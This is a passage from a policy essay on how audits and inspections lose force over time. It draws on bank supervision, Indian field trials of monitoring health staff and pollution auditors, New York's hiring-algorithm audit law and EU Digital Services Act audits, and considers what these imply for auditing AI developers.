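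The other result concerns the 1994 law itself. Before it, these banks had both state and federal oversight in every cycle. Congress introduced the alternation mainly to cut red tape, and supervision became significantly more lenient than when the tougher supervisor was involved every time. This is closer to open repeal than to decay, but few people would have recognised a measure to reduce duplicate paperwork as a decision to be easier on banks.

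It is less certain that the tougher ratings were right. States with more lenient supervisors had more bank failures, and their banks were worse at repaying government aid from the financial crisis. But a weak local economy could have caused both the leniency and the failures, especially since unemployment was the best predictor of leniency. Better evidence is that a wider gap between the two supervisors' ratings of a bank predicted later distress at that bank.

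The explanation for the leniency changed between drafts. In January 2012 Agarwal and colleagues wrote that capture by the industry could account for some of the differences between states. In the 2013 version they instead attributed the differences to concern for the local economy and to shortages of money and skilled staff, and found no support for corruption as a cause, including the hope of a later job in banking. The two explanations are closer than they seem, because a supervisor who spares local banks to protect local jobs may look captured from outside. But they would lead to different remedies, since a ban on taking jobs at banks would not fix a shortage of money or staff.

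### Audits in Puerto Rico that changed behaviour briefly

Audits can lose their effect on the people audited even when the overseer keeps its standards. Puerto Rico has routinely audited its municipalities and published the results since the 1950s. *Does Exposing Corrupt Politicians Reduce Corruption?* (Bobonis and Cámara Fuertes, 2009) compiles the corruption findings from 1987 to 2006. Some reports came out before an election and others after it, when voters could no longer act on them.

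*Monitoring Corruptible Politicians* (Bobonis, Cámara Fuertes and Schwabe, 2016) found considerably less corruption in municipalities whose audits came before the election. Mayors there were also more likely to win another term. But the next audits of those municipalities found no less corruption than elsewhere.

*The Dynamic Effects of Information on Political Corruption*, a 2011 draft by Bobonis, Cámara Fuertes and Schwabe, offers an explanation. Voters cannot see what a mayor does, so they rely on reputation. A corruptible mayor who expects an audit before the election behaves well and earns a good report. Voters then trust him, so he can be more corrupt in the next term. On this account, an approaching audit improves conduct but does not help voters choose honest mayors.

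The comparison would be misleading if auditors had tended to visit less corrupt municipalities before elections. This seems less of a concern than it would be if complaints had triggered the audits, because these audits were routine. Such a pattern also seems unlikely to explain why the difference later disappeared.

*Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?* (Avis, Ferraz and Finan, 2016) studied Brazilian municipalities chosen for audit by lottery. It found that a past audit reduced later corruption by 8%, mostly because officials became more afraid of non-electoral consequences such as prosecution. The effect of audits in Puerto Rico may have faded because their main sanction came only at elections, but two places are too few to establish that, and they differ in many other ways.

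### When there are more sites to inspect

Oversight can also weaken because the industry outgrows it. In *Scale and Capacity Limits in Decentralized FDA Food-Safety Enforcement*, Tchuente (2026) looked for the number of food establishments in a US county beyond which inspection begins to fail. He combined data from 141,982 FDA inspections between 2009 and 2019 with counts of food establishments in each county, tested many possible thresholds, and kept the one that best fit the data on severe findings. That threshold was 71 establishments, with a plausible range of 68 to 95.

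In counties with more than 71 establishments, the share of inspections with a severe finding rose faster with county size than in smaller counties, by about 0.7 percentage points more for each doubling in the number of establishments. That is a sizeable difference, since the average share was only 4%.

The evidence that coverage falls is weaker. Inspections per establishment were about 7% below the earlier trend for each doubling, but a result of that size would turn up about 9% of the time if there were no real change. The shortfall was larger in bakeries, warehousing and miscellaneous food manufacturing, at roughly 13% to 16% per doubling, and chance is an unlikely explanation for it. Among grocery wholesalers, the shortfall was small and uncertain.

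Tchuente describes the pattern as stable across different versions of the analysis. But in one of his checks, which measured county size by the number of establishments instead of its logarithm, the threshold moved to 111 and neither change of slope was detectable.

The study has two bigger problems. Severe findings may be more common in large counties only because stretched inspectors concentrate on the riskiest sites, as the FDA's drug inspectors did in 2021. Tchuente found no sign that inspectors in large counties prioritised businesses with recent severe findings, but they could have used other signs of risk. The study also mostly compares large counties with small ones in the same state, which differ in many ways besides their number of establishments, so it does not isolate what happens when a given county grows. The results make it plausible that growth erodes coverage, but following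 the same counties as they gained establishments would be a much better test.

### Familiarity and experience

Inspectors become familiar with a site in the same years in which they learn their job. Sending someone new to each site, an obvious response to the studies of repeat visits, may therefore mean sending a beginner. Managers told Short and colleagues that experienced auditors know tricks of the trade, such as how to tell that a factory employs children when none are there on the day of the audit.

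In that study, experience mattered more than familiarity. Reported violations rose with the number of years the longest-serving team member had spent at the firm, levelling off at around nine years. The published coefficients imply that a team whose longest-serving member had five years at the firm would report about 20% more violations than one whose longest-serving member had one year. If the experienced auditor had been to the factory before, the advantage would shrink to about 15% (1.20 × 0.96 = 1.15). Replacing her would therefore improve the audit only if the new auditor had similar experience, and a newcomer to the profession would make it worse.

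Florida's results seem to show the opposite. Inspectors who had done no more than 30 inspections reported 18% to 27% more violations than others. But Florida inspectors do more than 200 inspections a year, so this covers roughly their first two months, when they have just finished training and may report everything. When Jin and Lee split inspectors at the median level of experience, those below it reported about 6% more critical violations and 4% more non-critical ones, but slightly fewer risk factors. This is weak evidence that long experience makes inspectors worse.

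Jin and Lee adjusted for each inspector's usual strictness, in effect comparing her early work with her later work, while Short and colleagues compared auditors with different lengths of service. If weak auditors tend to leave, the second method will make those who remain seem to have learned more than they did. Neither study can separate veterans who overlook a violation from those who see it and decide it is too trivial to report.

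The kind of site probably also matters. A Florida inspector works through a list of 55 items, most of them visible to anyone with some training. Falsified payroll records are harder to spot, and problems at a frontier AI developer are presumably harder still, so a beginner's fresh eyes may not help as much there.

| Comparison | What it separates | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| New and returning inspectors at one site, adjusted for personal strictness (Jin and Lee) | Familiarity from differences between inspectors | Whether extra reports mean extra detection |
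| One inspector early and late in her career (Jin and Lee) | Experience from the tendency of weaker staff to leave | Whether veterans miss faults or excuse them |
| Auditors with short and long service at one factory (Short and colleagues) | Experience from the condition of the factory | Whether auditors improve or the weaker ones leave |
| Visits to this plant and to other plants, counted separately (Ball and colleagues) | Familiarity from general experience | Why the FDA sent someone back |

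Counting an investigator's visits to the same plant separately from her visits to other plants is the most useful of these designs, especially when she does not report the outcome herself. In most of the analyses by Ball and colleagues, experience at other plants made little difference to the risk of a recall. When they compared each investigator's inspections only with one another, each additional inspection at another plant was associated with a roughly 1% lower risk, while experience at the same plant was still associated with a higher risk.

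They also separated an investigator's consecutive visits to a plant from return visits after another investigator had inspected it. Each consecutive repeat visit was associated with a recall risk about 22% higher, and each return visit after another investigator's with a risk about 40% lower. If that holds up, knowing a plant is an advantage, and the harm comes from having the same person inspect it several times in a row. Only 423 visits were of the second kind, and the FDA may have had reasons for alternating investigators at those plants.

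A stronger test would choose sites at random and send two equally experienced inspectors to each, one who had visited before and one who had not. They would go a few days apart, in random order. Sending beginners to some of the same sites for the first time would separately show the value of experience. Another team could then recheck the sites to estimate how many faults each inspector had missed.

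## Field experiments on monitoring and auditor pay

If researchers randomly choose which sites get a new kind of monitoring, the monitored and unmonitored sites should differ only by chance at the start. If they later differ by too much to be chance, the monitoring very probably caused the difference.

Researchers have run randomized trials in India on the monitoring of government health workers and the independence of factory auditors. One of these trials lasted long enough to show that monitoring lost its effect over time.

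### Nurses in Rajasthan

Government nurses run small village health centres in Udaipur, a district of Rajasthan. A survey in 2002–03 found that the centres were closed 56% of the time, usually because the nurse had not come to work. Banerjee, Duflo and Glennerster (2008), in *Putting a Band-Aid on a Corpse*, tested whether monitoring and fines would improve attendance.

A local charity called Seva Mandir did the monitoring. It had already halved teacher absence in its own schools by tying pay to attendance. In November 2005 it agreed with the government to monitor one nurse at each of 16 randomly chosen two-nurse centres, three days a week. In January 2006 the district told all nurses to be at their centres every Monday, and asked Seva Mandir to monitor Monday attendance at 33 randomly chosen centres with a single nurse. Another 51 centres served as a comparison group.

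Monitored nurses had to stamp a register three times a day with a tamper-proof clock. In February 2006 the district's chief medical officer announced that a nurse who was absent on more than half of her monitored days in a month would lose pay for each absence, and would be suspended after a second such month. Seva Mandir only kept the records, and the health administration, which paid the nurses, had to make the deductions.

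The researchers did not rely on the registers to measure attendance. They sent staff on unannounced visits to both groups of centres, with these results for single-nurse centres on Mondays:

| Period | Monitored nurses present | Unmonitored nurses present |
|---|---|---|
| May–October 2006 | 59% | 30% |
| November 2006–June 2007 | 43% | 43% |
| July 2007 | about 25% | about 35% |

The early gap on Mondays is imprecise because it comes from only 146 visits. But across all days of the week, the monitored nurses were present about 24 percentage points more often than the others in those months, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. At the two-nurse centres, attendance on monitored days fell from over 60% in May 2006 to about 30% in July 2007, and the advantage over unmonitored nurses disappeared there too. About eighteen months after it began, the programme no longer had any effect.

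### How the exceptions grew

The penalties remained in force but stopped mattering because the rules allowed exceptions, and the exceptions multiplied. If a nurse had a government meeting, a survey or other health work away from the centre, the register recorded an "exempt day", which counted as attendance. Her supervisor at a larger health centre was supposed to verify the exemption. Days when the clock was broken went into a separate category.

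In February 2006, the monitored nurses at two-nurse centres were present for all or part of the day on about 55% of their monitored days. They were absent without an excuse on almost 20% and took casual leave on 5%. About 17% were exempt days, and the clocks were broken on about 3%.

Attendance then fell, but the registers showed no increase in unexcused absence. Unannounced visits in July 2007 found attendance of 30%. If attendance in the registers fell to the same level, and unexcused absence and leave together stayed at about 25%, exempt days and broken clocks must have grown from about 20% of monitored days to about 45%. This estimate is rough because the visits and the registers measured attendance differently.

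For example, a nurse with 12 monitored days in a month might come to work on four and stay home on the other eight. If the register records eight absences, she loses eight days' pay. If her supervisor accepts "survey work" as the reason for five of them, the register records three absences, well under half, and she loses nothing.

Banerjee and colleagues investigated whether the nurses really had more work elsewhere. The number of official meetings had not risen. The growth was in field activities such as surveys and immunisation, which nobody could check. The supervisors refused to share their lists of exempt days. Some of the clocks looked as if someone had thrown them at a wall, and nurses had told Seva Mandir that they would break them. Seva Mandir needed to meet a nurse to replace her broken clock, so she could avoid monitoring by staying away.

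Seva Mandir sent the chief medical officer graphs of the rising number of exempt days, so a lack of information did not cause this sidelining. Banerjee and colleagues suggest that health officials could not refuse the scheme, because it was the district head's idea, but also received the nurses' complaints. Cancelling the scheme would have been embarrassing, since it only required nurses to come to work half the time. Granting exemptions was easier, and it left the district head with no grounds for disciplining anyone, because on paper everyone had followed the rules.

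Patients were unlikely to object the way the organised supporters in Sabatier's theory would, because most villagers had already given up on the government centres and went to private or traditional healers instead. The centres saw no more patients than before even while the nurses' attendance was high, so few people outside the health service would have noticed when the nurses stopped coming.

The researchers all worked with the Jameel Poverty Action Lab (J-PAL), a centre for randomised trials at MIT. J-PAL's *Incentives for Nurses in the Public Health Care System in Udaipur, India* concludes that supervisors with any discretion over how to apply such incentives will quickly undermine them. That is a strong conclusion to draw from one district, but a later trial in another state gives it some support.

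### Thumbprints in Karnataka

In 2010 the state government of Karnataka designed its own system for monitoring staff at larger health centres, where doctors were present only 36% of the time. Staff gave a thumbprint at the start and end of each day, and a mobile phone link sent the data to a central office. Officials were supposed to deduct unexplained absences from each person's leave. *Deal with the Devil* (Dhaliwal and Hanna, 2014) evaluated the pilot, which put thumbprint readers in 140 randomly selected centres out of 322.

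Attendance rose by 14.7% overall. Nurses, pharmacists and laboratory technicians were present about 47% of the time at the monitored centres and 40% at the others. The difference among doctors was negligible (32% versus 31%).

Karnataka had tried to avoid what went wrong in Rajasthan by restricting supervisors' power to excuse absences and requiring them to enter each exemption into a system that state officials could see. Supervisors still approved most of the doctors' requests. State officials urged them to be stricter in a series of video conferences, but this had no effect on absence. Making the exemptions visible did little good because the state officials who could see them were unwilling to act.

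The state also failed to make the leave deductions, partly because of the procedure. To cut one day of leave, an official had to issue a notice, allow an appeal and then take the case through several levels of administration, according to *Deal with the Devil*, Hanna and Dhaliwal's slide presentation on the trial.

The other reason was that officials feared losing staff. Doctors could earn more in private practice, and many of the health centres were remote, so officials tolerated absence as part of an unspoken bargain. They eventually allowed doctors more exempt days than nurses. Supervisors expected doctors to come about half the time. When asked to rank their health centres from best to worst, supervisors gave rankings unrelated to attendance.

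Their fear had some basis. Doctors and nurses at the monitored centres were less satisfied with their jobs, even though nobody had docked their leave, and doctors felt the system undermined their authority. Those centres also found it harder to recruit nurses, pharmacists and technicians. An overseer who has few replacements for staff may be right to worry about driving them away, but staff who know this have little reason to fear the penalties.

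Monitoring reduced the share of babies born weighing under 2,500 grams by 26% in the areas around the monitored centres. But more women gave birth in hospitals instead of the health centres, the cost of giving birth rose, and fewer women knew about the state benefits they were entitled to. Better referrals by nurses may explain part of the move to hospitals. Dhaliwal and Hanna also suspect that some staff made up for their lost freedom by steering women to their private practices or keeping benefits meant for the women. If so, monitoring attendance encouraged other misconduct that the thumbprint device could not detect.

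The effect on attendance held steady for ten months and then declined somewhat. By then the official who introduced the scheme had left, his successors had not stayed long, and the researchers were less involved in running it. Hanna and Dhaliwal say the monitoring happened only because the research team kept pushing for it. A government that introduced the same devices without researchers might therefore see a smaller effect.

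### Factories that hired their own auditors

The trial closest to AI auditing took place in Gujarat, an industrial state with some of India's worst pollution. After farmers went to court in 1995 over factory waste in an irrigation canal, the Gujarat High Court required highly polluting factories to have an environmental audit every year, on top of the state's own inspections. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor, much as AI developers will under the Illinois law.

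The scheme had safeguards. Auditors needed technical qualifications and had to renew their certification every two years. An audit firm could work for the same factory for at most three years in a row, and the regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board, could disqualify anyone who filed a false report.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues report in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013) that the factories, the auditors and the regulator all agreed that the audits were unreliable. Factories paid about $480 for an audit on average, while a proper audit of a typical textile factory, with three visits and laboratory tests, cost around $800. At that price, some auditors had presumably not taken the measurements they reported.

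The regulator barely used the reports because it did not believe them. Manufacturers asked the High Court to scrap the audits, arguing that nobody followed them up. The court refused and told the regulator to make sure the data did not "collect dust" in its archives, as TaxGuru reported.

### Changing who chose and paid the auditor

The regulator worked with Duflo and colleagues to try a different system at 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. A lottery put 233 factories into the new system and left 240 in the old one. The new system worked as follows:

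- The researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
- A central pool, which the researchers had raised, paid the auditor a fixed $900, enough to do the work and make a small profit.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings without warning, typically about ten days later. Auditors knew that these back-checks were possible.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The more accurate half of the auditors received $1,050 per audit, the next quarter $800 and the least accurate quarter $700, which kept the average at $900.

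Near the end of the second year, the colleges also back-checked factories in the old system, without telling the auditors in advance. Auditors had reported 93% of the factories as within the legal limit for particulates, a common air pollutant, and 73% as just below it, at 75% to 100% of the limit. The back-checks found only 19% of factories in that range and 59% over the limit. The auditors seem to have written down whatever number would pass without attracting attention.

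Across all the pollutants, auditors in the old system falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system cut false reports by about 80%. The published results also allow a rough estimate of the detection rate:

| Readings over the legal limit | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| According to back-checks | 44.3% | 38.5% |
| According to auditors | 15.5% | 33.1% |
| Share of violations that auditors reported | about 35% | about 86% |

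The last row assumes that every reading an auditor reported as over the limit was actually over it. If some were not, the true detection rates are lower.

Some firms worked in both systems at once, and they reported 18 percentage points fewer readings as compliant at the factories in the new system, so the improvement did not come from attracting more honest auditors. This is unusually good evidence that the auditors already knew how to do the job and had been responding to whoever hired them.

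### The effect on pollution

About six months after the last audits, a separate survey found that the factories in the new system also polluted less than the other factories, by 0.21 standard deviations. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* gives the reduction as 28%.

Nearly all of the reduction was in water pollution and came from the dirtiest factories. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could be chance. The average reduction is also sensitive to a few extremely dirty factories in the old system, and falls to 0.11 standard deviations when Duflo and colleagues cap the highest 1% of readings. They argue that the extreme readings are genuine, because those factories had bad records and other samples from them were also high.

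The regulator's penalties explain why the dirtiest factories responded most. The regulator threatened closure or cut off the electricity in more than 70% of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where it was less than one and a half times the limit. A factory slightly over the limit therefore risked little from an honest audit. The auditors' detection rate rose for every kind of factory, but the correction rate seems to have risen mainly where the regulator was prepared to act.

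Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the new system cost $1,300 per factory and produced $7,300 in benefits from lower pollution. They ran a companion trial in which the regulator inspected some factories more often. According to a summary of the research grant on Grantome, the extra inspections improved compliance only modestly and at high cost, because the regulator had to inspect and threaten many factories to get a few to clean up. In Gujarat, at least, better audits seem to have been worth more than extra inspections.

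### What the regulator kept

In 2012 the regulator's leaders approved the reform, including a version of the back-checks. It took effect only in January 2015, because the High Court had created the audits and had to agree to any change. 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), a review by the non-profit that supported the trial, describes what followed.

The regulator adopted random assignment and fixed fees. Software now picks the auditor, so neither officials nor factories can influence the choice. But in 2019, more than four years after the reform took effect, officials were only reading the auditors' reports, and nobody was repeating the measurements on site. A former official told 3ie that the regulator had taken up the suggestions that were "practicable" and kept the rest for later. 3ie thought shortages of money and staff, or the influence of existing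 auditors, might explain the delay.

The regulator still used random assignment in April 2020, when it postponed that year's audits because of the pandemic but said it would allot auditors "through randomization" (Simpliance's *Gujarat Pollution Control Board (GPCB) Issues Office Orders* (2020)).

It is much less clear whether the audits stayed accurate. In 2022 India's national auditor, the Comptroller and Auditor General (CAG), published a check of 26 audit reports from 2017 to 2019. CAG's *Other important issues*, a chapter of its study of air pollution in Gujarat, found that auditors' measurements did not match those from the regulator's inspections and automatic monitors. Only six reports calculated the factory's total emissions, and five of those got the figure wrong. The regulator had not raised the missing figures with the auditors, and the public could not read the reports. CAG concluded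 that the scheme's purpose was "defeated".

This suggests that the regulator was still neglecting the reports years after the High Court had told it to use them. It does not show that false reporting had returned to its old level. The chapter does not report how many measurements disagreed or in which direction, and pollution varies from day to day. The 26 sites also included refineries and power stations, which are very different from the small and medium-sized factories in the trial.

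The regulator had also become more stretched. In February 2018 the state abolished 223 of the regulator's 728 posts. Between 2007-08 and 2019-20, the number of permits it had granted under the main pollution laws more than tripled, from 9,251 to 30,964, but the number of samples it took each year rose by only a quarter, so samples per permit fell from about 2.1 to 0.8. On-site back-checks would have competed for the same scarce staff and money, unless the regulator had charged factories for them.

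The missing back-checks matter because Duflo and colleagues designed the parts of the reform to support one another. Random assignment stops a factory from shopping for a lenient auditor, and a fixed fee stops it from paying more for a more favorable report. But a factory can still bribe the assigned auditor, who runs little risk in accepting without back-checks. Gujarat therefore adopted a different system from the one in the trial. Its effect could be nearly as large or much smaller, and only a new round of back-checks would show which.

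Odisha and Andhra Pradesh considered similar schemes, but as of 2019 they still let factories certify their own compliance. In August 2025 the national government issued rules for environmental audits across India. Vision IAS's *Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025* (2025) reports that the rules include random assignment of registered auditors. Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025* argues that gaps in transparency and in the division of authority could undermine the auditors' credibility.

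### From factories and clinics to AI companies

In Gujarat the researchers changed how auditors were assigned, paid and checked at the same time, so the trial cannot show how much each change contributed. The bonuses may have had an effect of their own, because auditors' pollution readings in the new system had been gradually falling during the first year, as the factories cleaned up, and then jumped when the bonuses began. But every auditor in the new system became eligible at the same time, so something else that changed that season could explain the jump. The trial provides no evidence that central payment would work well on its own, and Duflo and colleagues doubt that higher fees would have done much without monitoring.

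The trials were also short. If the Rajasthan researchers had stopped in October 2006, they would have reported that monitoring roughly doubled Monday attendance, and they would have missed the collapse that began the next month. The Gujarat trial ran for two years with no obvious loss of effect, but Duflo and colleagues warn that the results might weaken over a longer period if back-checkers began to collude with auditors.

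It is less clear how far the results apply to AI. The experiments checked things that a second team could verify, such as whether a nurse was at her post, or a chimney's emissions, which could be measured again with the same equipment. Some parts of an AI audit can be checked in a similar way, for example by rerunning a sample of safety tests on the same version of a model. Other parts depend on judgement, such as deciding whether a developer took a warning seriously enough, and two honest auditors could disagree. Paying auditors for agreement with a back-check would then partly reward them for guessing the second auditor's opinion.

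There are also far fewer frontier developers than factories in Gujarat. A regulator that assigned auditors by lot would have only a few qualified firms to choose from, and some might already work for the developer being audited or for a rival. A large AI company is also better able to resist a regulator than a small textile factory, whose electricity the regulator can cut off.

Auditors need time to learn how complex organisations work, and Duflo and colleagues suggest that assignments longer than a year may suit such cases. A longer assignment would help an auditor understand an AI company, but it would also mean repeated visits by the same person, a pattern that was followed by more product recalls at medical device plants.

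## Algorithm audits already required by law

For several years, New York City has required yearly independent audits of hiring software, and the European Union has required them for the largest online platforms and search engines. Under both laws, companies hire their own auditors, as factories in Gujarat did before the trial there.

### New York's rules for hiring tools

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* was the first law in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithms. It applies to software that scores, ranks or screens candidates for jobs and promotions. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The employer must also post the results on its website and tell candidates about the tool. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) began enforcing the law on 5 July 2023.

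The main figure in each audit is the impact ratio, the rate at which the tool selects one group divided by the rate for the group it selects most often. If a tool passes 30% of men and 24% of women, the ratio for women is 0.8. Auditors calculate these ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two. US regulators commonly treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer that publishes a ratio of 0.5 has complied with it. Other discrimination laws still apply.

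The city's rules also give auditors a lot of discretion. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that auditors largely decide how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Most employers lease their tools from vendors, so neither the employer nor its auditor can usually see the software's training data or inner workings.

Employers decide for themselves whether the law applies to them. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Two employers could use the same tool and only one might need an audit, depending on how each describes its hiring process.

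*Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) points out that enforcement relies on complaints. A job seeker can report an employer that has no audit, but she is unlikely to know whether software screened her application, let alone how much weight the employer gave its score. The city keeps no central register of audits she could consult. Penalties run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

### A search of 391 employers

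In October and November 2023, 155 students at Cornell University searched for audits and candidate notices from 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each. Wright and colleagues checked the students' findings and emailed the employers, which turned up two more audits. In total, 18 employers (5%) had posted an audit and 13 (3%) a notice. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City, 14 had posted an audit.

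The true rate among ordinary employers was probably even lower than 5%, because before drawing their sample the researchers had added employers whose audits they had already found in a pilot search that summer. There were 14 such employers, and the researchers drew the 391 at random from a list of 511, so if all 14 were on that list, about 11 would have been in the sample. However, the students did not apply for any jobs, so they could not see notices that employers sent only to applicants.

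The low count does not prove that employers were breaking the law. An employer with no posted audit may not use a hiring tool, may have decided its tool is not covered, or may be withholding a bad result. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", because an outsider can count the employers that comply but not those that don't. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them, and another had stopped using its tools for jobs in New York City.

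The results look suspiciously good. Only 9 of the 386 posted impact ratios were below 0.8, yet auditors interviewed for a companion study said many hiring tools, perhaps most, fall below that level. Several auditors said clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer had posted an audit with ratios below 0.8 and removed it before the students began their search, though the employer may have stopped using the tool.

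An employer could have a sensible legal reason to hide a bad audit. A single violation, at $1,500 a day, would cost at most $547,500 a year. A discrimination lawsuit could cost far more, and the posted audit would be evidence for the plaintiff. This penalises honest employers, because those with the worst results have the most to gain from not publishing them.

### The comptroller's audit of the city

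In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public agencies, published a review of how New York City had enforced its AI hiring law, Local Law 144. The review covered July 2023 to June 2025, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the comptroller found enforcement "ineffective", citing poor handling of complaints and inaccurate checks on employers.

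*NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, a post on a technology vendor's blog, reports that the city received two complaints in two years, and that it checked 32 companies and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17. The staff also made 12 test calls to see how the city handled complaints.

The comptroller's review was in effect a back-check of the city's work. If all 17 problems were real violations, the city's detection rate was at most 1/17, or about 6%. Some might not have been violations, because the law might not have covered the company's tool, a question the students could not answer either. But even if only five were violations, the city would have missed most of them.

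### New York since the audit

DCI Consulting reports that the city agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations. The department has a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that in his first ten months the department gained money, staff and a research and analytics division, and that algorithmic decisions were among his early priorities. In October 2026, The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reported that the city's AI strategy emphasises enforcing existing laws.

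It is unclear how much of this effort has gone into hiring audits. Pricing and subscriptions have also been early priorities. The law firms and vendors that predict tougher enforcement of Local Law 144 sell compliance services. The department may have more power than it has used. Wright and colleagues wrote that the law gives it no power to investigate without a complaint, but WilmerHale notes that the commissioner can issue subpoenas. The city would need to settle the legal question of whether he could use one to find out how an employer weighs a hiring tool's score.

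New York's regime seems to have been weak from the start rather than to have decayed. The city wrote the narrow definition of a covered tool before enforcement began. The pilot search found 14 employers with posted audits a month after enforcement began, and the larger search found 18 a few months later. By mid-2024 Wright and colleagues knew of no complaints, and a year later there had been two. None of these figures suggests that the regime once worked well. If Levine does enforce the law, the regime will have grown stronger with age, which Bernstein's theory would not predict. A new search of the same 391 employers would show whether more of them now post audits.

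### How Europe audits large platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) sets stricter rules for online services that reach at least 45 million people a month in the EU, about a tenth of its population, than for smaller ones. The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces the stricter rules. Each of these services must pay for an independent audit every year. The auditor judges whether the service complies with dozens of obligations, from publishing terms in every official EU language to reducing "systemic risks" such as harm to children or to public debate.

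Auditors have published two full rounds of reports, in late 2024 and late 2025. A third was coming out in late 2026, and some reports were still missing on 1 December, according to Scott and Jahangir (2026) in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*. The regime will soon also cover ChatGPT, a leading AI developer's main product. The Commission designated it as a very large search engine in August 2026, according to Peers (2026) in *Digital Services Act*. It has until the end of December to comply, according to Telecompaper's *ChatGPT, Roblox, Reddit designated under EU's Digital Services Act*. If ChatGPT follows the timetable of earlier designations, its first audit report will appear in late 2027.

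The large accounting firms EY, Deloitte and KPMG carried out 17 of the first 19 DSA audits (Albert, 2025, *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*). Only two of the 19 services, X and AliExpress, changed auditors for the second round.

KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) compares the two rounds of audits. KPMG audits platforms under the DSA, so it has some interest in showing that the audits work.

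| | 2024 round | 2025 round |
|---|---|---|
| Services with a published audit | 19 | 23 |
| Negative overall opinion | 84% | 83% |
| Obligations with a negative opinion | 11% | 6% |
| Obligations with a positive opinion and comments | 17% | 15% |
| Obligations with a positive opinion | 72% | 79% |

Two more services, Temu and the pornography site XNXX, should have been in the second round but had published no report by December 2025.

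The overall opinions make the auditors look much stricter than they were. One failed obligation is generally enough for a negative overall opinion. If an auditor judged 30 obligations and each had an independent 6% chance of failing, 84% of services would fail overall. Auditors also handle the overall opinion inconsistently. In 2025, X's auditor gave it a negative overall opinion because of the Commission's many investigations, although it gave no negative opinion on any single obligation. The auditor of Facebook and Instagram responded to the same problem by giving no overall opinion.

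### Better platforms or softer auditors

Negative opinions on individual obligations fell by almost half just as most auditors were returning to a client for the first time. The studies of restaurants and factories would lead one to expect some fall for that reason alone. But platforms had also had a year to fix what the first audits found. The shares of services that failed particular obligations help a little in telling these explanations apart:

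| Obligation | Negative in 2024 | Negative in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Tell people promptly what happened to content they reported | 15% | 43% |
| Give priority to reports from officially recognised "trusted flaggers" | 0% | 23% |
| Process reports of illegal content properly | 36% | 14% |
| Give users reasons for restricting their content | 26% | 5% |
| Avoid manipulative design | 26% | 5% |
| Offer recommendations that don't rely on profiling | 22% | 0% |

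Auditors failed many more platforms on the first two obligations, which would be unlikely if they had generally become more lenient. Wikipedia is another counterexample. It was the only service with no negative opinions in 2024, but the same auditor gave it the highest share of them in 2025.

At least part of the improvement therefore seems real. However, the 11% and 6% appear to leave out obligations on which the auditor reached no conclusion. If an auditor replaces a negative opinion with no opinion, the platform's record looks better even though its compliance hasn't changed. The second round also included four services that had never been audited, so the two rounds did not cover quite the same services.

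### What the auditors don't test

The audits are weakest on systemic risks, which matter most to many of the DSA's supporters. Albert reviewed all 19 first-round reports and found that auditors mostly checked whether a platform had documented its risk assessment and linked each risk to a countermeasure, but seldom whether the assessment was right. For example, a platform must assess the risks of a major new feature before launching it. Auditors of AliExpress, Booking.com and Google Search recommended clearer policies on when to do this, but did not say whether any particular launch should have had an assessment.

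Other researchers want auditors to examine the services more directly. *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026), which studied EY's audits of Facebook and Instagram and KPMG's audit of TikTok, argues for testing the platforms' algorithms. *Doing Audits Right?* (2025) considers how auditors could sample content and analyse whether it is legal. Auditors also do not always get the evidence they need. X's first auditor reported that the company claimed to have a separate assessment of data-related risks but never produced it, and in 2025 Zalando's auditor often had too little evidence to reach a conclusion. Readers of the reports also struggle to judge the audits, because auditors describe their methods and evidence vaguely.

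Auditors can reasonably answer some of this criticism. There is no settled benchmark for how much a platform must do about, say, harm to public debate, so a stricter auditor would have to invent one. KPMG attributes the many comments on systemic risk partly to how broad and subjective the rules are, and asks for more guidance. It also reports that auditors often tested the outcome of a process when a platform's internal controls were too weak to rely on. For recommender systems, no platform had controls good enough for an auditor to rely on them alone.

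Auditors have a weaker case for giving no opinion on obligations the Commission is investigating. An industry group that includes EY, Deloitte, KPMG and BDO advises them to do this in many cases, because the Commission may hold evidence that the auditor hasn't seen. Albert suspects that auditors also fear legal trouble if the Commission later disagrees with them. The public then gets no independent opinion on the obligations that worry the regulator most. Auditors could instead give an opinion based on the evidence they have and state that the Commission may know more.

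The Commission had not formally addressed this practice by December 2025. It has responded to the lack of benchmarks in at least one area, by issuing guidelines on protecting children in July 2025. Scott and Jahangir found that most companies compared themselves with those guidelines in their 2026 reports. The Commission also runs its own investigations, which it can start without auditors. By KPMG's count, it had sent 58 requests for information and opened 15 investigations, three of which had ended. One of the three ended with a fine, of €120 million on X in December 2025 for breaking transparency rules. The Commission has since fined AliExpress €550 million over illegal, unsafe or counterfeit products.

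### How X changed its auditor

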